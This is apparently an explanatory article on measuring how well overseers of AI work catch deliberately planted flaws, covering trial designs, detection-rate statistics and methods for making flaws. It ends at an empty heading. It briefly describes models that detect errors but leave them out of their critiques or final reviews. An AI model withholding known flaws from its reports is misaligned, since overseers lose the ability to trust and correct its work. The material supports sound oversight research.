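# Planting known flaws in AI work to measure how many an overseer catches

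## Why researchers plant flaws in AI work

Researchers plant flaws in AI work to measure how well an overseer checks it. A researcher plants an error in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a data analysis, records what the error is and where it is, and gives the work to the overseer to check. After enough rounds, the researcher can estimate how often the overseer misses errors of that kind.

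The overseer is the person, model or team that checks the work. Suppose a model writes a program of forty thousand lines, and the overseer reviews it, reports six bugs and approves the rest. Those six could be nearly all of the bugs or a small fraction of them. Nobody can tell which from the report alone, because a careful review of a fairly clean program and a careless review of a bad one can both turn up six bugs. Finding out would require ground truth, a trusted answer to whether the work is correct, but anyone who had that for the whole program would hardly need the overseer.

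The lack of ground truth becomes a bigger problem as models improve. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge model output reliably. The lack of ground truth also makes it harder to build a better overseer. Research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot reliably judge alone, often gives the human evaluator an AI assistant. The assistant might point out real errors. It might also push every evaluator toward the same mistaken verdict, a worry that Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, raised in *Language and Human Alignment*, a lecture for Stanford CS25. Without ground truth, it is hard for researchers to tell which of these is happening.

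A planted flaw is an error inserted on purpose, whose location and nature the researcher has recorded. It therefore provides a small amount of ground truth. The work before the flaw is added is called the parent, and the work with the flaw is called the altered version. Natural flaws are errors the AI made while doing the work, and these are what people ultimately want the overseer to catch.

### Checking outcomes and paying experts

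Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the older ways of measuring progress on oversight into two groups. One relies on outcomes, which somebody observes by running the code or performing the experiment. To test an overseer this way, researchers can collect programs that a model wrote, some of which pass a set of tests and some of which fail, and ask the overseer to tell them apart without running anything. Leike described such a trial from OpenAI, in which some reviewers had help from a model trained to point out bugs. Those reviewers did better on average, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. A trial like this is attractive because its flaws are natural, in that the model made them while trying to solve the problem.

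Overseers can't always check AI work by running it and looking at the outcome. Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent harmed a person somewhere in a long series of actions, which nobody would want to find out by letting the actions play out. A research plan has no test suite, and a program's test suite covers only the behavior somebody thought to test.

The other group relies on people who know more than the overseer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the best-known version, called sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it into an experimental protocol. It needs a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the technique under study to try to get reliable work out of the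 model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the participants believe they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. If the grade is bad, the researchers revise the technique and start again. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, people who have no clinical training and may not consult the medical literature try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then judge the attempt.

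In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests in place of the experts. People who could chat with a model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The trial also showed that it can be hard to find the right gap in ability. Each test had five participants, and the researchers set one aside on each for being too good. On the test of specialized exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four, and also beat the model.

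Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who may lack software expertise steer a model, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the output. But Leike listed several weaknesses of the method in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Experts make mistakes, and their time is expensive. The participants also need some grasp of the subject. When Leike's team gave a bug-finding assistant to people who could not program, those people did not know what to ask it. And experts disagree about a great deal in alignment research, the task Leike most wanted to supervise. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* acknowledges that when a task is beyond the best available expert, researchers can only hope that what worked in sandwiching experiments carries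 over to it.

### A randomized trial with altered responses

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk given at a workshop for machine learning researchers, describes three conflicting requirements for a good test of oversight. The task should come from the real world, it should be too hard for people to judge unaided, and somebody has to know the right answer. Real, hard tasks rarely come with a known answer. To get around this, Leike proposed an "RCT with perturbed answers", a randomized controlled trial on responses that may or may not contain a deliberate flaw.

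1. Take a real request and a model's response to it, for instance something that a person asked ChatGPT.
2. Make the response worse. One could also repair a fault in it, but Leike expected that introducing one would generally be much easier.
3. Pick the original or the worse version at random and show it to an evaluator, who sees only that version and does not learn which it is.
4. Let the evaluator work alone in some trials and with AI assistance in others.
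5. Ask whether the response is the flawed one or, more precisely, ask for the flaw.

The random draw matters because evaluators who knew that every response contained a planted flaw would keep looking until they found something, and one who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Including untouched originals shows when evaluators object to responses with no planted flaw. Researchers then compare evaluators with and without assistance to measure how much the assistance helps. If the assisted evaluators find more of the planted flaws, the assistant has directed them to flaws the researcher knows are there.

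Leike credited the idea to a colleague at the workshop who appears in the transcript as "William Sonius", almost certainly William Saunders. Leike said the team had already used the design in its "critiques paper", which is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Leike co-authored that paper, a study of flawed summaries. Saunders's online profile also describes work at OpenAI on using models to critique other models.

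Either people or a model can plant the flaws. Leike saw reasons to prefer a model, since the flaws have to be subtle enough for humans to miss, though one could also have people write them and discard any that other people find. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked how strong the model should be, Leike suggested making it about as strong as the assistant, so that the assistant could in principle recognize each flaw. But the assistant might then recognize the flaws as its own work. An audience member had earlier raised the broader worry that any edit may disturb a text's statistics, which an evaluator could detect without understanding the error. Leike agreed that such cues could be quite difficult to remove, and left open how much they would matter in practice.

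The same pairs allow another measurement when the overseer is a model. Researchers train one copy of the model to pick out flawed versions and ask another copy to write critiques. If the first copy detects flaws much more often than the second mentions them, the model has information about errors that it leaves out of its critiques. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap and told Filan that a large gap would be very worrying.

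In the July 2024 talk, Leike called the altered responses "tampers" and applied the idea to the action records of AI agents as well as to single answers. He warned that the distribution of tampers, meaning the mix of kinds and difficulties, matters a lot and is hard to make natural. OpenAI's bug-finding model had done well on tampers drawn from the same distribution as its training data, which Leike thought was to be expected. As a next step, he proposed training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible. (The website that hosts the recordings of this talk and the earlier one seems to have swapped their titles. The list of *alignment workshop talks* from 2023 gives the earlier talk the title now on the later one.)

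### What the researcher knows about the altered version

The design works even if nobody knows how good the parent is. Suppose the parent contains an unknown number of natural flaws, *k*. The altered version then contains *k* + 1, provided the planted error is a real one and does not undo or hide an existing error. Nobody learns *k*, but the researcher knows how the two versions differ and can observe whether the overseer notices the planted error. Leike said in both talks and in the Stanford CS25 lecture that the original does not have to be correct, because the altered version is very probably worse either way.

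Filan pressed Leike on how likely it is that a planted flaw really makes the work worse. If an AI can make bad work look good, perhaps it can also make a harmless change look like damage. Leike answered that whoever relies on the flaw can check the reason the altered version is worse, which is much easier than judging the work as a whole. Leike also conceded that "ground truth" was probably the wrong phrase for the result. That concession seems fair, but it doesn't seem to weaken the method much, because a person who trusts a planted flaw has to be right about only one recorded change, not the whole forty-thousand-line program.

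A small example shows both the strength of the method and where it can go wrong. Suppose that somebody asks a model for a moving average, the mean of each run of consecutive values in a list, and the model writes these ten lines of Python:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    """Return the mean of each run of `window` values."""
    if window < 1 or window > len(values):
        return []
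    total = sum(values[:window])
    means = [total / window]
    for i in range(window, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - window]
        means.append(total / window)
    return means
```

On the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with a window of two, the function correctly returns 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. To plant a bug, the researcher changes `values[i - window]` in the eighth line to `values[i - window + 1]`. The function now subtracts a number that is still inside the window instead of the one that just left, and it returns 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The first mean is still right, which makes the bug easier to miss. The researcher records the line, the change and an input that exposes the bug.

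An overseer then receives one of the two versions. If it is the altered one, replying that the eighth line subtracts the wrong element counts as a catch, but replying only that the code looks unreliable does not, even though that is true.

The parent also has a flaw. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, and this function's running total carries rounding errors into later means. If the list holds the floating-point numbers 10<sup>16</sup>, 1, 1 and 1, the parent gives 0 instead of 1 for each of the last two means. An overseer who reports this has found a natural flaw. The experiment did not depend on anyone knowing about it, because the altered version still keeps a running total and also fails on ordinary lists.

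A catch or a miss is informative only if the planted flaw is real. If a researcher changes `window < 1` to `window <= 0`, the function behaves identically for every whole-number window, so an overseer would be right to let the change pass. Software testers have planted bugs in programs for decades, a practice called mutation testing, and they call such a change an equivalent mutant.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A shifted index is a slip visible in a single line. The rounding fault comes from the choice of method, and every line of the function presumably does what its writer intended. An overseer could catch nearly every shifted index and still miss most faults of the kind the model produced here. McAleese and colleagues, who paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code, acknowledge that those bugs do not come from the natural distribution of model errors.

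## How catches become a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the overseer catches. If a researcher plants *S* flaws and the overseer catches *s* of them, the rate is *s*/*S*, so catching 15 out of 20 gives 75%. The rate depends on what the researcher counts as a catch, and it means little until the researcher knows how often the same overseer objects to work with no planted flaw.

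### What counts as a catch

Under the most lenient rule, the overseer makes a catch by saying that something is wrong with the work. A stricter rule requires the overseer to locate the flaw, and the strictest requires a correct explanation of it. For the moving-average function with the shifted index, "This function has a bug" is a catch only under the most lenient rule. "The bug is in line eight" also locates the flaw, and "line eight subtracts a number that is still inside the window" explains it.

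Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, scored one set of verdicts in several ways. A language model told to check every step reviewed 400 records of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of them with one planted flaw each. Of the 300 altered records, it flagged 85.7%. It both flagged the record and named the right step in 72.3%, and both flagged the record and named the right type of flaw, out of six, in 61.0%.

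Some of that drop comes from the answer key, not the overseer. In one type of flaw, the agent stopped too early, so the mistake was a missing action. Mohammadi's key placed the flaw at the last step the agent took, and the overseer got no credit for pointing to the step that should have come next. With the other five types, the overseer located every flaw it detected. The types also overlap. When the agent looked up the policy for a product that did not exist, the overseer usually labeled this a wrong tool call instead of an invented argument, which is a defensible reading. A researcher who wants to score locations or explanations has to decide beforehand which alternative answers to accept.

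The gap between flagging and explaining can be much wider. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models correct and buggy versions of 114 circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware description language. Most of the bugs were natural flaws, left by models that had tried to write the circuits. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the real defect in only 41%. Across all twelve models, though, 94% of the flags on buggy designs cited the real defect. The lenient rule therefore inflates detection rates far more for some overseers than for others, and it tends to do so most for those that also flag much of the sound work.

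Changing the overseer's information can also affect flagging and locating differently. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well models found the first wrong step in worked solutions, with and without being given the answer. With the answer, the share of flawed solutions they missed fell from 38% to 17%. But flags after the first wrong step rose from 21% to 35% of the total, and exact hits rose only from about 26% to 38%.

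Researchers adapt the rule for what counts as a catch to the task. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They counted a catch only if the model named the document and gave its replacement as the reason. A model that criticized the answer's content instead had detected a problem without identifying the planted one. *ProReviewer* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, counts a catch only if it appears among the weaknesses in the final review. The reviewing model recorded some planted errors in its own log but left them out of the review.

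The best rule seems to depend on what happens after the flag. A bare flag may be enough if it sends the work to an expert who will recheck everything. If somebody has to repair the flaw from the overseer's report alone, the report must identify the flaw correctly, and an error that stays in the log counts as a miss.

### The interval around the rate

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of an overseer's detection rate. The textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S*), where *p* is the proportion of flaws caught and *S* is the number planted. This formula is unreliable when *p* is near 100%, as it is likely to be for a good overseer. If the overseer catches all 20 flaws, 1 − *p* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though the true rate could be lower.

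Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results from known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The Wilson interval did well even in small samples. Its formula is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*S*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S* + *z*²/(4*S*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*S*)

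where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 catches out of 20, it runs from 53% to 89%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

A common alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 15 out of 20 it runs from 51% to 91%. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary, though a cautious researcher might not mind that. Neither they nor Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the bootstrap for small samples. The bootstrap builds an interval by resampling the observed results, and it too fails when every result is a catch, because all the resamples are then identical.

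If an overseer catches all *S* planted flaws, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*S*, a bound known as the rule of three. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *S* independent trials is (1 − *m*)<sup>*S*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*S*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Sixty consecutive catches are therefore compatible with a miss rate of 5%, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive catches.

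The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking model raised none on 100 clean records. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 3%, but the paper gives 3.6% because it uses a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of the whole 5% in one.

### Several flaws in one document

These formulas treat planted flaws as independent trials, which flaws in the same document usually are not. An overseer who understands the document may find most of them, one who has misread it may find none, and one who finds a single flaw may stop looking for the rest.

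Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, planted one, three, five or nine security vulnerabilities per file in code from GitHub and asked models to list every type present. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the planted flaws when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. In Python files, its rate rose from 51% to 59%. A detection rate measured on files with many flaws therefore may not hold for files with a single flaw, and it's hard to guess whether it will be too high or too low.

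Even if crowding doesn't change the average rate, it makes the estimate less certain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) corrects for grouped results by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group. If each document has *m* flaws, and the results within a document have correlation *ρ*, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, if a researcher plants five flaws in each of 20 documents and the correlation is 0.5, the variance triples, and the 100 flaws give about as much information as 33 independent ones. In real results from a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

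Flaws in different documents can be related too. One of Mohammadi's flaw types added an invented promise, always one of the same four sentences, to the agent's final reply. The step-checking model caught one of the sentences all 8 times it appeared and caught the other three once in 42 combined appearances. The overall rate of 9 out of 50 therefore mostly reflects how often that one sentence came up, rather than how well the model detects invented promises.

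Researchers handle this by treating the group as the unit of analysis. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of medical agents and computed intervals by resampling whole tasks, which kept records from the same task together. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups its results by planted error, which gives 145 groups. Accounting for groups can make intervals much wider. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models in strategic games, intervals that did so were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals on the same results.

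Bowyer and colleagues caution that Miller's correction still gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. If enough documents are available, a simpler approach is to use many of them and plant one flaw in each. Several altered versions of one parent document still form a group, even if each has only one flaw.

### Subtracting the flags on parents

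An overseer that flags everything catches every planted flaw. One small model in Mohammadi's test nearly did this, flagging 397 of the 400 records. It caught 99% of the altered records but also flagged all 100 clean ones.

One way to keep indiscriminate flagging from inflating the detection rate is to limit how much the overseer can flag. In *FLAWS* (2025), models search scientific papers for planted errors, and a catch is an excerpt that overlaps the erroneous text. *FLAWS* limits the number and length of the excerpts because a model that returned the whole paper would otherwise succeed every time. Another way, used in Leike's randomized design, is to also show the overseer the original versions without planted flaws, then subtract the rate at which it flags those from the rate at which it flags the flawed versions.

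Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the share of altered versions that the overseer flags and *f*<sub>0</sub> the share of their parents that it flags. Paired discrimination is the difference, *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>. It is zero for an overseer that flags everything or flags at random.

Suppose an overseer flags 40 of 100 parents and 70 of the 100 altered versions. Then *f*<sub>0</sub> is 0.4, *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0.7 and paired discrimination is 0.3. Ghafouri writes the same quantity as a count of pairs:

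(*b*<sub>10</sub> − *b*<sub>01</sub>) / *n*

Here *b*<sub>10</sub> is the number of pairs in which the overseer flags only the altered version, *b*<sub>01</sub> is the number in which it flags only the parent, and *n* is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, a score of 0.3 could come from counts of 30 and 0, or from 42 and 12. In the second case, the overseer flagged 12 pieces of work but not the worse versions of them, which suggests that its verdicts are partly noise. The 95% interval is also wider in that case, at about 13 points either side of the score by the usual approximation, compared with about 9 in the first. Miller recommends paired comparisons because they gain precision whenever the two sets of results are positively correlated.

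Paired discrimination has a ceiling, however. An overseer that flags 40% of parents can't score above 0.6, even if it notices every planted flaw. A researcher may prefer to know *d*, the chance that the planted flaw itself triggers a flag. An altered version can draw a flag because of something that was already in the parent, which happens with probability *f*<sub>0</sub>. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>, only the planted flaw can trigger one. If the planted flaw acts independently of whatever already triggers flags, then

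*f*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>)*d*

and solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>)

With the numbers above, *d* is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The overseer would have flagged 40 of the 100 altered versions anyway, and flagged 30 of the other 60 because of the planted flaws.

Nobody observed whether the overseer also noticed the planted flaw in those 40 documents. Assuming independence means assuming that it did so half the time, as in the other 60. If the 40 were messy documents in which earlier problems distracted the overseer, it may have noticed none of the planted flaws, and its true rate over all 100 would be 30%. If it read them closely, it may have noticed all of them, and the rate would be 70%. So, provided that a planted flaw never removes a flag, paired discrimination and the raw flag rate are the lower and upper limits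 on the share of planted flaws the overseer noticed, and *d* is a guess between them.

Asking the overseer to locate the flaw narrows this range a lot, because the researcher can then see whether the overseer pointed to the planted flaw in the 40 documents too. The parents are still useful, since an overseer might have objected to the same line before anyone changed it. But the researcher can't use them to tell whether overseers react to signs of editing instead of to the error. To check for that, Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of fields in a request.

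### Flags on parents that nobody has graded

If somebody has confirmed that the parents are sound, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the false-alarm rate. Mahmud's reference circuits had passed simulation tests, and Mohammadi's clean records came from a script that follows the rules by design. But planted flaws are most useful for work that nobody can grade, and in such work a flag on a parent may be a false alarm or may point to a real flaw.

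Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their benchmark. They assumed that the original GitHub files had no vulnerabilities, so a model that found a real one in the original code lost points for it. The penalty was probably small in their C files, where the models reported almost nothing except the types of vulnerability that had been planted. It could be much larger for an overseer that searches more thoroughly.

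In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) show how misleading an incomplete answer key can be. They asked coding agents to find bugs in 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, then compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug on that list. Counting the rest as false alarms would have made the agents look far less accurate than they were, because a panel of models examined a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. The panel's members were among the models being tested, but a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings on which both reached a verdict.

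Paired discrimination doesn't require anyone to grade the parents, because the natural flaws are in both versions. But it can give a better overseer a lower score. Suppose two overseers each have a 50% chance of reacting to a planted flaw. The first flags 10% of the parents, and the second flags 40% because it finds natural flaws that the first overlooks. They flag 55% and 70% of the altered versions, so their paired discrimination is 0.45 and 0.30.

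Dividing by 1 − *f*<sub>0</sub> gives both overseers a *d* of 0.5, which removes the penalty but gives the second overseer no credit for its extra finds. These numbers would all be the same if the extra flags were all false alarms. To tell real finds from false alarms, somebody has to grade at least a random sample of the flags on parents. If the flags point to particular lines, this should often be feasible even when grading the whole work is not.

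### Estimating how many natural flaws remain

Planted flaws may also help to estimate how many natural flaws an overseer has left behind. The software engineer Harlan Mills suggested this for computer programs, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force. Suppose a program contains an unknown number *N* of natural flaws. The researcher plants *S* more, and the overseer finds *s* of the planted flaws and *n* natural ones. If the overseer finds both kinds at the same rate, then *n*/*N* is about equal to *s*/*S*, and

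*N* = *nS*/*s*

For example, if the overseer finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 natural ones, the program had an estimated 30 × 20/15 = 40 natural flaws, of which 10 remain.

Biologists have long used the same reasoning to count animals, in a method called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what share of it has tags. If every fish is equally easy to catch, that share should be close to the share of all fish in the lake that have tags. The total number of fish is about the number they tagged times the size of the second batch, divided by the number of tagged fish in that batch.

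Planted flaws correspond to the tagged fish. In the example, 20 flaws were planted, and 15 of the 45 flaws in the second batch are planted ones, which puts the program's total at 20 × 45/15, or 60 flaws. Subtracting the 20 planted flaws leaves 40, as before. In general, *S*(*s* + *n*)/*s* − *S* simplifies to *nS*/*s*.

The 1977 report derives the estimate more formally by comparing the program to an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws a batch at random without replacement, the number of red balls follows the hypergeometric distribution. The total that makes the observed draw most likely is approximately the one the simple ratio gives. That ratio is undefined if the overseer finds none of the planted flaws, so the report also considers a version that adds one to each of the three counts before dividing, then subtracts one from the result. In the example, this changes the estimate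 of natural flaws from 40 to about 39.

When counts are small, one catch more or less can change the estimate considerably. In the report's illustration, a program has 20 marked errors and a debugger finds 25 errors in all. The estimated total is 125 if four of the 25 are marked, 100 if five are, and 83 if six are. In the example with 15 catches out of 20, the Wilson interval for the detection rate is 53% to 89%. Dividing the 30 natural flaws found by those two rates gives a total of 34 to 56, so between 4 and 26 could remain. This range doesn't account for chance variation in the number of natural flaws found.

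Unequal detection rates can distort the estimate more than chance does. Suppose the overseer catches natural flaws at half the rate of planted ones, 37.5% instead of 75%. Then the 30 natural finds imply 80 natural flaws, and 50 remain instead of 10. The counts would not reveal this, because the overseer has still found 15 planted flaws and 30 natural ones. In the course notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, Cameron (2013) treats the planted rate as a measure of testing in general only on the assumption that planted faults represent actual ones. In practice, Mahmud's models missed a larger share of real bugs than of planted ones in the same circuits.

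It's less obvious whether flaws also have to be equally hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test with 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the planted and the natural errors varied widely in how hard they were to find.

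This variation doesn't bias Mills's estimate if the planted flaws have the same mix of difficulties as the natural ones. It does bias a variant without planted flaws, which the 1977 report credits to M. Hyman. Two people search the program independently, and the flaws the first person finds serve as the tags. Suppose that half of the natural flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery by each person, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. In a program with 100 flaws, each person finds about 50, but they have about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 50 × 50/41, or 61 flaws instead of 100. If a researcher planted flaws with the same half-and-half mix, a single overseer would find about half of the planted flaws and half of the natural ones, so the estimate would be correct. Planting therefore has an advantage over a second reviewer, but only if the researcher can match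 the natural flaws' mix of difficulties, which is unknown.

### When flaws are rare

Experiments with planted flaws usually contain many flawed pieces of work. Three quarters of Mohammadi's records had a flaw. Real work may have far fewer flaws of the same kind. If so, a flag is less likely to be correct, even if the overseer's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed, and an overseer catches 90% of the flawed pieces but raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. The overseer flags 45 flawed pieces and 95 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. In general, if *q* is the share of work that is flawed, *r* is the detection rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *qr*/(*qr* + (1 − *q*)*a*).

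The work without a flag looks better as flaws become rarer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the share of it that is still flawed as *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all work that the overseer flags. In the example, 5 flawed pieces remain among 860, or 0.6%. For the same overseer at three frequencies:

| Share of work that is flawed | Flags per 1,000 pieces | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged work that is flawed |
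|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 0.1% |

When flaws are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate greatly change the share of flags that are right, and a small set of clean work can't measure those differences. Mohammadi's step-checking model raised no false alarms in 100 clean records. If 5% of records were flawed, all of its flags would be right at that rate, but only 55% would be right if its true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, the top of the confidence interval. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of buggy circuits but rejected 59% of correct ones. If 5% of circuits had bugs, only about 8% of the circuits it rejected would be buggy.

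## Making a planted flaw and checking that it is one

All of these calculations assume that every planted flaw is a real error. If a tenth of the edits are not real errors, an overseer that catches every real error will still seem to miss a tenth of the flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used a model to help plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers and named verification as the bottleneck.

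To plant a flaw, the researcher chooses an original piece of work and a kind of flaw, makes the edit, repairs whatever now contradicts it, and records where the flaw is and how serious it is. The researcher then checks that the edit is an error. Many experiments also filter out flaws that are too easy to find.

### Choosing the parent and the kind of flaw

When they can, researchers plant flaws in work that somebody already trusts. *FLAWS* uses papers that had passed peer review at a machine learning conference, because an overseer that reported a serious mistake already in the paper could lose credit for missing the planted one. The papers were also recent, so that models were less likely to have seen the originals in training and recognize the change from memory.

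For code, a trusted parent is usually one that passes its tests. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in projects that train machine-learning models, where the test is the trained model's score on its task. They kept a project only if it ran quickly, its score was stable from run to run, and its score changed when the code changed. If edits never changed the score, nobody could use it to confirm a bug.

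Researchers can choose the kind of flaw from a list. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) listed 33 kinds of error for scientific papers, grouped by subject (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) and severity (subtle, clear and blatant). In nearly every paper, they planted one error for each of the twelve combinations of subject and severity, spread over three copies so that no copy had more than four.

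A list of error types makes it easy to compare detection rates across types, but it covers only the errors its makers thought of. In *FLAWS*, a model instead extracts each paper's main claims and plants errors that undermine them. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) map how a paper's results support its conclusions and how those conclusions support its main finding, then break one of the links. They might present a correlation as causation, or weaken a result that a conclusion relies on.

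### Who writes the flaws

The easiest way to make flaws is to have a program apply fixed rules, such as swapping an operator, shifting an index or changing a unit. It can do this thousands of times with little computation. The flaws tend to be small and local, like the shifted index in the moving-average function. A fixed rule would probably not have produced that function's rounding fault.

People who know the subject can write flaws that depend on what the work means and explain why each one is an error, as the contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code did. Their time is expensive, so handmade collections tend to be small. HumanEvalFix, a standard test of bug repair with handwritten bugs, has only 164 programs and an average of 1.1 changed lines per bug, according to *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues,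 2026).

A general-purpose model will write a flaw on request, without a list, for little more than the cost of running it. But its flaws are often too easy to spot. In DebugBench, a collection of programs in which GPT-4 planted bugs, Szalontai and colleagues found comments such as "Here is the bug". More than half of the buggy Python programs there (832 of 1,414) weren't valid Python, so a computer would have rejected them before any overseer looked. *FLAWS* also got superficial mistakes at first, then rewrote its instructions to demand a conceptual flaw that fits its context and that a reader can detect from the text alone.

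To get less obvious bugs, Szalontai and colleagues trained a model on real mistakes people had made. They collected pairs of similar programs that the same person had submitted to the same online programming problem, one rejected and one accepted. After filtering, they used the remaining 10,310 pairs to train WizardCoder, an open model, to turn the correct program into the buggy one.

When models had to write out the whole buggy program, they often returned the original unchanged. So the researchers had WizardCoder write a diff, which marks the lines to delete and insert. For the moving-average function, a diff could delete the eighth line and insert the same line with the shifted index. The researchers generated ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs and discarded any result that was a duplicate, wasn't valid Python, was identical to the original, differed from it too much or still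 passed every test. About 37% survived, and the resulting collection of 12,629 buggy programs is called MegaBugFix. Half differ from the original by three lines or fewer, and the most common symptom is a wrong answer rather than a crash.

As evidence that the bugs are realistic, the researchers report that four small models got better at repairing bugs from two other collections after training on MegaBugFix. This evidence seems weak because the bugs in one of those collections, HumanEvalFix, are planted too. In addition, the training pairs record mistakes made by people solving short exercises, whereas an overseer of AI has to catch a model's mistakes. A model's own rejected and corrected attempts could presumably serve as training pairs instead.

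The remaining option is to put back a mistake that somebody made and later fixed. Such flaws are realistic but laborious to collect. According to Szalontai and colleagues, BugsInPy has 493 bugs from 17 Python projects, and the older Defects4J has 357 from five Java programs. Errors in papers are even harder to collect because, as *FLAWS* points out, retraction notes often don't specify the error. A model may also have seen the fix in training if it is public.

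### Repairing contradictions and recording the flaw

An edit to one part of a document often makes it inconsistent with another part. If a researcher changes a number in a table, the abstract may still give the old one. Whether to fix the mismatch depends on which flaw the researcher wants to plant.

Zubeldia and colleagues often change one passage and leave the rest of the paper as it was, because the inconsistency is the flaw they want to plant. In one abstract they changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140, while a table in the same paper still listed 14. In *FLAWS* and in Dycke and Gurevych's work, the planted flaw is faulty reasoning, so the models also revise the other passages that depend on the change. In one of Dycke and Gurevych's examples, a score in a table drops from 0.907 to 0.807, and the stated result changes to match.

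If someone plants a flaw by changing a number everywhere it appears in a paper, the paper reports a different result. A reader has no error to find unless one of the paper's conclusions depends on the old number.

A flaw that affects several passages also needs more than one recorded location. Changing an algorithm's stated objective, for instance, could make its stated complexity wrong in another section. *FLAWS* therefore uses a fresh copy of the model to list every passage the flaw affects, and an overseer gets credit for pointing to any of them.

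A planted flaw's severity can be labeled in advance or measured. Zubeldia and colleagues label it, and warn that a "subtle" error in mathematics may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" error in a citation. Wu and colleagues measure it by how much each bug changes the project's score. They call a change of less than 0.1 mild and a change of 1 or more catastrophic, but these labels are comparable only within one project because projects use different scores.

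### Checking flaws by running the work

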